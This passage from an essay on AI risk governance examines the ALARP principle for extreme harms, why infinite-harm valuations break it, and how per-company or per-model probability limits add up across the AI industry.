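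For the most extreme harms, Feakins and colleagues propose Britain's principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. They note that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it seems to make the risk infinite. The principle doesn't solve this problem, because any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is ever disproportionate. It works only with a finite value for the harm or a separate limit on its probability.

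A probability limit also has to specify what it covers. If five companies each accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If each company applied the limit to every new model separately, the total risk could be several times higher. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly avoid this because they cover all the company's models together. Nobody assesses the whole industry's models together, so several developers could each stay within the limit while their combined risk reached a level that would be unacceptable from a single company.
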